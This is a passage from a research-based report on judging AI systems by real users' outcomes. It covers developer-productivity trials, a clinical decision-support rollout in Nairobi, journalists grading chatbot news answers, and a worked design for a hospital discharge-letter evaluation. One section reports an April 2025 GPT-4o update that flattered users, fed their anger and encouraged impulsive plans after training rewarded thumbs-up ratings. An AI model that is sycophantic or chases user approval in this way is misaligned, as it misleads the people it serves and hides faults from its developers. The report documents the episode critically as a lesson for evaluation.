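ChatBench's main finding is that the gap between the two models narrowed greatly when people used them. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone, by 9 when people could go straight to the chatbot, and by 5 when people had to try each question themselves first. For a company choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one, testing the models alone would overstate how much its users would gain from the expensive one.

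Some of the gap between benchmark scores and users' accuracy came from the format of the test. Benchmarks often require a model to answer with only a letter, without any working. These scores differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average. When the researchers let the models answer in free text, as a chatbot normally does, the difference fell to 10 points. Evaluators could make this change without recruiting participants.

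The remaining difference depended on what people typed. Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, where the user entered the question almost word for word and submitted the model's answer. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user wrongly answered a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%, often because the user had asked a related question or left out part of a mathematics problem.

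Users also sometimes did better than the model alone. With Llama, they were more accurate than the model on 44% of the questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, they were more accurate on 15% and less accurate on 57%, as expected given that GPT-4o made fewer mistakes for them to catch.

The chatbots still helped most people. Among those who first answered alone, AI assistance corrected 54% of wrong answers and spoiled 10% of right ones. If someone would get a share p of the questions right alone, the expected gain is therefore

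0.54 · (1 − p) − 0.10 · p = 0.54 − 0.64 · p.

A person who gets half the questions right would gain 22 points, while someone who gets about 84% right would gain nothing. In reality the two rates would vary with the person's skill, and some people might have corrected themselves on a second look without help. Still, the formula illustrates why a model that is very useful to a beginner can be useless to an expert.

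AI looks much better in ChatBench than in the Oxford trial, and one reason may be the comparison group. People working alone in ChatBench had only their own knowledge, whereas the Oxford control group could look things up. A chatbot can be more useful than no help at all without being more useful than a good website. Evaluators should therefore compare a new system with what people would otherwise use.

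### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of developer speed, which supplied the issues for METR's expert review of AI code. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and they chose their own tools and tasks. They listed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in the first half of 2025.

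The outcome was the time taken, including any changes that the project's reviewers asked for. The researchers estimated

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI forbidden] − 1,

adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take. The estimate was +19%, meaning that tasks took longer with AI, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. Before starting, the developers had predicted a reduction of 24%. After finishing, they believed AI had reduced their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%.

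The times in this estimate were also the developers' own reports, but they recorded them task by task, and the researchers could check many against screen recordings. Developers predicted how long tasks would take reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and real times, but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so it's hard to notice when AI is making a task slower. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have felt like working faster.

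The recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, and cite an earlier experiment in which AI made programmers 56% faster at building a simple web server. That task was much closer to a benchmark because it was self-contained and came with visible tests.

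METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Its February 2026 update reports that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the new developers 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

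A trial can miss a large effect when participants hold back tasks. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose someone has one such task and nine others that take an hour either way. AI cuts the total from 29 hours to 11, a saving of 62%, but a trial that includes only the nine would show no effect.

The first trial probably had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tasks developers were willing to submit, and AI may have been more useful in the rest of their work.

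Time also became harder to measure. Some developers in the second trial ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

The alternatives also have problems. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in the 2025 trial. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's staff merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that the new code is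 as good and as concise as the old, which may well be false. When AI was allowed in the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they took longer to finish.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, leading AI models were outperforming experts on some benchmarks of biological knowledge, which suggested that AI could help beginners a great deal. That possibility worries governments and AI companies because some laboratory skills can also be used to cause harm. But the benchmarks consist of written questions, and laboratory work also takes practical skill.

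Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the written results carried over to laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of procedures without guidance from staff. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

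The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people can learn things from watching a procedure that they can't learn from text.

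The trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Participants with AI tended to get further through the steps even when they didn't finish, and an analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the benefit for a typical task at a factor of 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The result is good evidence against the large effect the forecasters expected, but it does little to show that the models made no difference.

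The result was very different for biology problems that could be solved on a computer, without a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of such problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better still. As in Oxford, people failed to get the most out of the models, but these models were so much more accurate than unaided novices that even partial use brought a large gain. The gap between a model's score and its users' score is therefore a poor guide to how much the users gained.

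### Tasks on which AI helped more than its own score implied

A person and a model can sometimes do together what neither can do alone. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants access to ChatGPT and training in its use. All the consultants then attempted three data science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group on all three, though not as high as expert data scientists. Someone who had tested only the model would have expected it to be of little use for these tasks.

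In other experiments, the gains roughly matched test results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised study in which AI agents helped people reproduce the computations in scientific papers faster. Agents had reached the top of the scale on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for this task. The study had only five participants and 20 papers, and the participants were co-authors who knew when they were using AI. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports a larger experiment by researchers at Bocconi University, in which access to ChatGPT improved the work of more than 1,000 students on a realistic assignment. OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, collaborated on the study.

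Having people correct a capable model's work doesn't always improve it. Khajehpour and Pina (2026), in *Human, AI, or both?*, had 11 groups of management students prepare the same economic presentation by hand, with GPT-5 alone, and by correcting GPT-5's version. The average grades were 81, 85 and 84 out of 100. The students' corrections raised the grade in three groups and lowered it in five, and the students spent most of the time GPT-5 saved in drafting on fixing its work. This was a classroom exercise without random assignment, but the results contrast with the Kyoto trial, where doctors' editing improved most aspects of AI-drafted letters. The contrast suggests that the value of human review depends on how well the reviewers know the subject.

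### What students can do afterwards

An essay written with AI may get a better grade even though its author has learned less. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) measured essay quality and learning separately by testing 210 undergraduates with AI and then without it. The students had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Some were randomly assigned access to generative AI through a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Human and AI graders who didn't know which group a student was in gave higher ratings to the essays written with access to AI.

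All the students then took a multiple-choice test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use it scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, or 6.3 percentage points above the other group's 56.3%. A week later, they were 0.27 standard deviations ahead on a longer test. Only 69% of them had used AI. If the other 31% gained nothing from having access, the immediate effect on those who used it was about 0.25 / 0.69, or 0.36 standard deviations.

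With two equal groups of 105, a simple comparison would have a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. Students who had been allowed to use AI were also more likely to break the rules during the test, which may have inflated their scores. The experiment is therefore moderately good evidence that AI can help people learn.

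Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found the opposite in experiments with 1,222 people. AI improved performance on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension while people had it. When they lost it after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The results may differ because of how people used AI, since someone who gets an answer from a chatbot gets little practice at solving the problem. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 44% of the students with access had AI explain difficult concepts and only 16% had it draft answers, so most of them still had to do the thinking.

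A tool designed for learning can also fail to help. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial with 2,379 students at a large American university, described in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, and students participated much less in the courses' online activities. The consultants in Wiles and colleagues' experiment did better with ChatGPT, but afterwards showed no sign of being better at answering technical questions without it. That may be acceptable for a consultant who will always have the tool, but not for a medical student who has to recognise its mistakes.

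### Cost, delay and what outlasts the models

Random assignment provides strong evidence of cause in these experiments, but only for the people, tasks and models they include. Realistic conditions are expensive. The Oxford participants earned less than £3,000 between them, whereas the developers in METR's first trial were paid about $74,000. That estimate assumes about 490 hours of work at $150 an hour, since the 143 hours of labelled recordings made up 29% of their working time. The biology trial scheduled nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory time and still had too few successes for a firm answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that such studies drop statistical tests and instead describe in detail how people use the system. Those descriptions are valuable, but without a comparison group nobody can tell which successes would have happened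 without AI.

Publication takes time too. Bean, Payne and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published their article in a journal 16 months later. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the eight-week biology trial. The participant in METR's first trial thought it would be a mistake to still cite its result three months later.

The percentages go out of date faster than the reasons behind them. A newer model might ask where a pain is when a patient doesn't say, and an evaluator can check this in a few dozen conversations without repeating the Oxford trial. Finding out whether patients then make better decisions would still take a new experiment. Bean, Payne and colleagues say it's unclear whether higher benchmark scores will bring better results for users or only widen the gap between the two.

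A hospital could run a small trial by randomly choosing which discharge letters doctors draft with AI. This would largely avoid METR's problem of held-back tasks, because every discharged patient needs a letter. If writing times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the letters are independent, 100 letters in each group would give the hospital an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 4 minutes per letter. Rare harm is much harder to detect. If AI raised the share of letters with a dangerous omission from 2% to 4%, the hospital would need about 1,100 letters in each group for the same chance of detecting the increase, and someone would have to check every letter against the patient's records.

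## Evidence from systems in use

An experiment with recruited participants leaves out much of what happens at work, such as slow software, a full waiting room and warnings that people have learned to click away. Including these requires studying a system while people rely on it. In 2025, Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, studied an AI assistant in use by its clinicians. The study is a good example of manual outcome evaluation in a live service because doctors graded the records of thousands of ordinary visits.

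### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi's clinics

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a year's internship and treats everything from colds to chest pain. When a clinician finishes part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, the assistant, AI Consult, automatically sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red light. Clinicians can ignore a yellow light. They have to acknowledge a red one before they continue, but they still make the decision.

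In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the rollout from 30 January to 18 April 2025. In each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians the tool, so a patient's group depended on which clinician they saw. The comparison covers 57 clinicians with the tool, 49 without it, and almost 40,000 visits. The software also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have received.

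The researchers then took a random sample of 5,666 visits and gave the records to 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya. The doctors knew what resources the clinics had, but nothing about the tool or the study. They scored the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment each from 1 to 5, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) | Reduction from March onwards (95% interval) |
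|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

From March onwards, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. Two doctors reading the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Neither knew which group the visit came from, so their disagreement would tend to make a real difference between the groups look smaller rather than create a false one.

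A bigger worry is that the doctors graded only the written records of visits. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. When a note doesn't mention a symptom, the doctor grading it can't tell whether the clinician never asked about it or asked and didn't write it down. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than in the care, especially for history-taking, which improved most. Better notes are a less convincing explanation for the drop in wrong prescriptions.

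### Why the first month went badly

The tool barely affected diagnosis and treatment in the first month. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, and the share was about the same whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda's staff sat in on consultations to find out why. Many clinicians' systems were so slow that the advice arrived too late to use, so engineers reworked the software until a response took under three seconds on average. Staff also adjusted the instructions to GPT-4o so that it stopped recommending tests the clinics didn't have.

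In March, managers and respected colleagues began to coach the clinicians. Penda told each of them how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

A benchmark score for GPT-4o would not have helped predict this change, because Penda used the same model throughout. Early in the rollout, an infant with low oxygen died after the software had generated several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. A test of the model alone would have scored those warnings as successes, but red warnings did not reliably appear on the screen at the time, and it's unclear whether the clinician saw them.

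Penda made these changes at roughly the same time and for everyone with the tool, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of faster software or more practice. The number of unresolved warnings is also a poor measure of success once managers rank people by it, because a clinician can turn a light green by adding the right words to the record. The doctors' ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that the lights were informative. The doctors found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the final light for the diagnosis was red and in 20.5% where it was green.

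The improvement also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which matters in a busy clinic.

OpenAI funded the study, chose the doctors who rated the records, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several authors worked for OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings make it hard for conflicts of interest to lead to a false result, but the authors could still choose which findings to emphasise. A later trial with different funding is a useful check.

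### What happened to the patients

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer.

The study's figures help explain why better work might not show up in such calls. One prevented treatment error in about 14 visits is 7.2 per 100. If that is a 12.7% reduction, the doctors must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool. Yet more than 95% of the patients who answered felt better. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover even after imperfect treatment, so preventing some errors can't change the recovery rate much.

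An evaluator who counted every patient lost to another clinic as a failure would have favoured the worse prescriptions. Of the patients who received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expect.

The main outcome of the later trial was patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Researchers who didn't know which group patients were in phoned them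 after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. Some adjustment was necessary because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics (one contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it), but the result deserves caution because the adjustment reversed the direction of the difference.

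The panel also graded 2,000 records, and again they were better with the tool. The odds that the panel would find the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high as without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The trial found no clear improvement on narrower checks, such as whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly or whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure.

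The panel judged about 92% of 1,000 red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. It began in the same clinics four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably already learned from the tool, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

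The trial was big enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller, more plausible effect. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 12.7%, as it did treatment errors in the first study, the rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. A trial would need about 90,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting this, or about 135,000 with the allowance Agweyu and colleagues made for patients who share a clinician. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000. The evidence that AI Consult improved the records is quite good, but it is consistent with either a modest benefit to patients or none. Most organisations could not afford a trial large enough to settle the question, so in practice they often have to rely on grading the work.

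### Journalists grade chatbots' news answers

Evaluators can also manually grade products they don't control. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to have journalists grade chatbots' answers to questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, based on their audiences' real searches, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

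The 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without seeing which chatbot had written them. They checked accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a judgement that isn't in the source) and context, and recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues for each. For accuracy, a significant issue was one that could materially mislead a reader. They judged each answer by what was known on the day the chatbot gave it.

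Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini raised the overall figure considerably. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants (about 34% on average). The rate also varied by subject. Excluding sourcing, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

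These grades are more informative than a factual quiz would be, because an answer can have every fact right and still present satire as news or attribute a claim to a broadcaster that never made it. But the test differed from ordinary use, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources, and broadcasters that normally block chatbots from reading their articles lifted those blocks. Both changes could affect the sourcing figure in particular.

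The project teams rechecked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant. This would remove false alarms more easily than it would find errors the journalists had missed, so the 45% figure is more likely to be too low than too high under the study's own definitions. However, the journalists didn't assess short answers written by colleagues under the same conditions, so it's hard to say how much worse the chatbots were than a hurried reporter. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for readers, and they use the report to argue for more control over their content. Hiding the chatbots' names protects the comparison between products from bias, but the journalists could still have been too strict with all of them.

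The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier. Among the answers it assessed, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. Some of that improvement may come from the change in questions. The EBU notes that the broadcasters had to choose the second set further in advance, so it contained fewer fast-moving stories, which chatbots tend to get wrong.

### Voting deadlines before the 2026 midterms

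Questions about how to vote are easier to grade, since a stated registration deadline is either right or wrong, and a wrong one can keep someone from voting. Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search. The nonprofit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers across 63 closely contested races and reports large differences between products and between English and Spanish.

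McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. The share of wrong or outdated answers was about 10% for ChatGPT, 25% for Copilot and 33% for Claude. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

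Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version. The objection is reasonable in principle, because Wang and colleagues found that the same model can score differently in the two settings. The reply is reasonable too, and asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and comparing the answers would settle the matter. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, so the October figures for Copilot may already be out of date.

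The 13.9% is an average over test answers, not the share of voters who received a wrong answer. That share would be nearer 10% if every voter had used ChatGPT and nearer 33% if every voter had used Claude. To estimate how many people were misled, one would also need to know how many asked, what they asked and how many checked the answer on an official site. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The October figure counts wrong and outdated answers but not incomplete ones, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence that chatbots improved in between.

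### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Companies with many users can measure more than outside testers can. In an A/B test, they can give a new version to a randomly chosen group of users and compare that group's reactions with everyone else's. The test involves real users and real requests, but it can still mislead if it measures the wrong outcome.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its offline tests had looked good and that users in its A/B tests had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to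 approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the favourable test results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI thought that training was part of the cause. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The developers also used users' approval as evidence that the training had worked, which was unlikely to reveal problems with training the model to earn that approval.

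Afterwards OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing, and invite some users to try new versions early. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

The episode is good evidence that user ratings can miss a serious fault. It's weaker evidence that expert testers' impressions are reliable, because OpenAI didn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they object to half of all updates, one correct objection means little. A company could measure testers' reliability by recording every tester's verdict before each release and comparing it with what happened later. Here too, OpenAI was studying its own product, but self-interest is less likely to distort an admission of error than a success story.

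### Twice the code

Software companies keep detailed records, so they are good places to study what happens to AI output after someone accepts it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company. Its chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so the researchers think their results are closer to the best case than to the average.

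The developers reached the target in April 2026, ten months later. The researchers couldn't simply compare AI users with everyone else, because early users had already been much more productive. Instead they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use hadn't changed:

effect = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before).

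If AI users went from 10 to 16 pull requests a month while other developers went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect would be 4 pull requests a month, not 6. By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated. But developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so someone who began using AI heavily just as they took on a busy new project would make AI look more effective than it was.

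The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat, and so did the share that needed fixes after merging. This is somewhat reassuring about quality, but at a constant rate, the number of reverts still grows with the number of changes. At a 2% revert rate, a company that merges 1,000 changes a month undoes 20, and one that merges 2,000 undoes 40. A revert also requires somebody to notice the problem. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The flat revert rate could therefore mean that the code was as good as before, or that it was somewhat worse and fewer people were looking closely.

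Reviewers outside this company are also under pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey of 239 people, 77.8% of whom said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the extra code reaches users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The gap between 180% and 30% could arise even if most of the new code was useful. Each release may contain more changes than before, and with these figures it would contain a little over twice as much coding activity. Testing, review and deciding what to build may also take as long as before. But the downloads suggest that users gained less than the coding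 figures imply.

The two studies agree fairly well. The company that He and colleagues studied doubled its merged changes because it measured and asked for them. Merge counts and revert rates don't show whether its customers got a better product. A hospital could make the same mistake if it counted how many discharge letters its doctors finished per hour but never asked family doctors whether they could use the letters.

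### Collections of failures

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue from 28 deployment cases in education, healthcare, software engineering and law that disappointing results after good benchmark scores are a systematic problem. They sort the failures into three kinds. Developers may optimise a convenient measure instead of the real goal, as when a program writes fluent legal citations to cases that don't exist. Developers may also mistake users' good results with AI for lasting skill. Finally, an average may hide poor results for some groups.

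The classification is a useful checklist, but the cases can't show how common the failures are, because they were included to illustrate failures and people tend to document a deployment when something has gone wrong. Twenty-eight failures would be alarming among 40 deployments but unremarkable among 40,000, and nobody knows the total. Some of the systems also aren't generative AI, including COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and a sepsis prediction model that missed 67% of cases after doing well in its developer's own tests. These cases are fair warnings about evaluation in general, but they provide little evidence about language models.

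Organisations can estimate how often their AI systems fail if they count successes as carefully as failures. For example, a hospital can learn what goes wrong with AI-drafted letters by collecting complaints. To estimate how often letters go wrong, it also has to record how many it sent and check a random sample of those that nobody complained about.

### How organisations decide what to deploy

People who choose AI systems for a living seem to use benchmarks as a first filter, which is a sensible way to use indirect evidence. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 researchers, policy analysts and product staff in the United States in September 2024. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score did not guarantee deployment.

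Academics in the study were mostly content with public benchmarks as a measure of research progress. Product and policy staff often found them inadequate for real decisions, and some built their own tests. Even these task-specific tests often weren't enough. The researchers recruited a small sample through professional contacts, social media and referrals from other participants, so the interviews are better evidence of why people distrust benchmarks than of how many do.

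Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build or run AI agents and studied 20 deployments in depth for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. People who already see the output that often can judge it with little extra work.

The survey shows that human evaluation is common, but it does not show that organisations do it well. Human evaluation can mean a panel of doctors grading a random sample without knowing its source, as at Penda, or a manager reading a few outputs and deciding they are good. OpenAI had several kinds of human reactions before it released the GPT-4o update, and the kinds that were easiest to count were misleading.

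## How a manual outcome evaluation is designed

The value of human grading depends largely on choices that evaluators make before anyone reads an output. A fictitious hospital illustrates these choices. It discharges about 500 patients a week and is considering a model to draft their discharge letters. A doctor would edit and sign every draft before it went to the patient's family doctor. The hospital's results are also invented, but the formulas and published studies are real.

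### The decision, and what to test

The hospital first writes down which results would lead to which action. It will introduce edited drafts if the evidence indicates that at least 75% of letters are usable and at most 1% of high-risk patients' letters contain a severe error. If only the second condition fails, it will introduce the drafts for everyone except high-risk patients. If the first fails, doctors will keep writing the letters themselves.

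These thresholds are value judgements. Managers estimate that about 80% of the current letters are usable, and they would accept a slightly lower share if letters arrived on the day of discharge. Setting the thresholds now makes it harder for an enthusiastic manager to lower them later.

The decision also determines what to grade. The hospital would never send an unedited draft, so it needs to test edited ones. For six weeks, the doctor who treated each sampled patient writes the usual letter, which the hospital sends. A colleague on the same ward who hasn't read that letter edits the model's draft, and the hospital keeps the edited draft for grading. *Reality Check* (2025) similarly describes field testing as observing people while they use a system under semi-controlled conditions, and points out that evaluators can do it before release.

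The colleague knows the patient less well than the treating doctor does, and so may miss mistakes the doctor would have caught. On the other hand, people tend to edit more carefully when they know someone will grade the result.

### Which letters, and how many

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply measurement methods from the social sciences to generative AI. They advise evaluators to specify a population before deciding how to sample from it. A sample of typical requests shows what an ordinary user is likely to encounter, while a sample of hostile requests is more useful to developers looking for faults. The hospital's population is all the patients it discharges.

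Cases picked by hand may not resemble the usual mix of patients. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by drawing 100 emergency visits at random. For *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, clinicians at a network of five London hospitals chose 52 hospital stays that differed in specialty, complexity and length. The researchers used 43 of them to develop a system based on GPT-4 and kept nine for testing. Variety helps with development, but nine cases are very few for a test. Even if all nine letters had been acceptable, the true share of acceptable letters could have been as low as 72%, because a system with that share would still produce nine acceptable letters in a row about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

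The number of letters depends on how precise the answer has to be. If a share p of letters is usable and the hospital wants a 95% interval that extends a distance d on either side of its estimate, it needs about

n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / d²

letters. For a pass rate near 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

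This formula assumes that the letters are independent, but letters about the same doctor's patients tend to resemble one another. If a doctor keeps sparse notes, for example, the model has little to work with and all of that doctor's patients may get poor letters. Suppose the sample contains m letters per doctor, and the grades of two letters from the same doctor have a correlation of ρ. The hospital then has to multiply n by

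1 + (m − 1) · ρ.

With 10 letters per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, which raises the required sample from 246 letters to about 357. With 50 letters per doctor, the factor would be 3.45 and the hospital would need about 850 letters. Taking a few letters from each of many doctors is therefore better. This hospital has 36 doctors who discharge similar numbers of patients, and it draws 10 patients at random from each, 360 in all.

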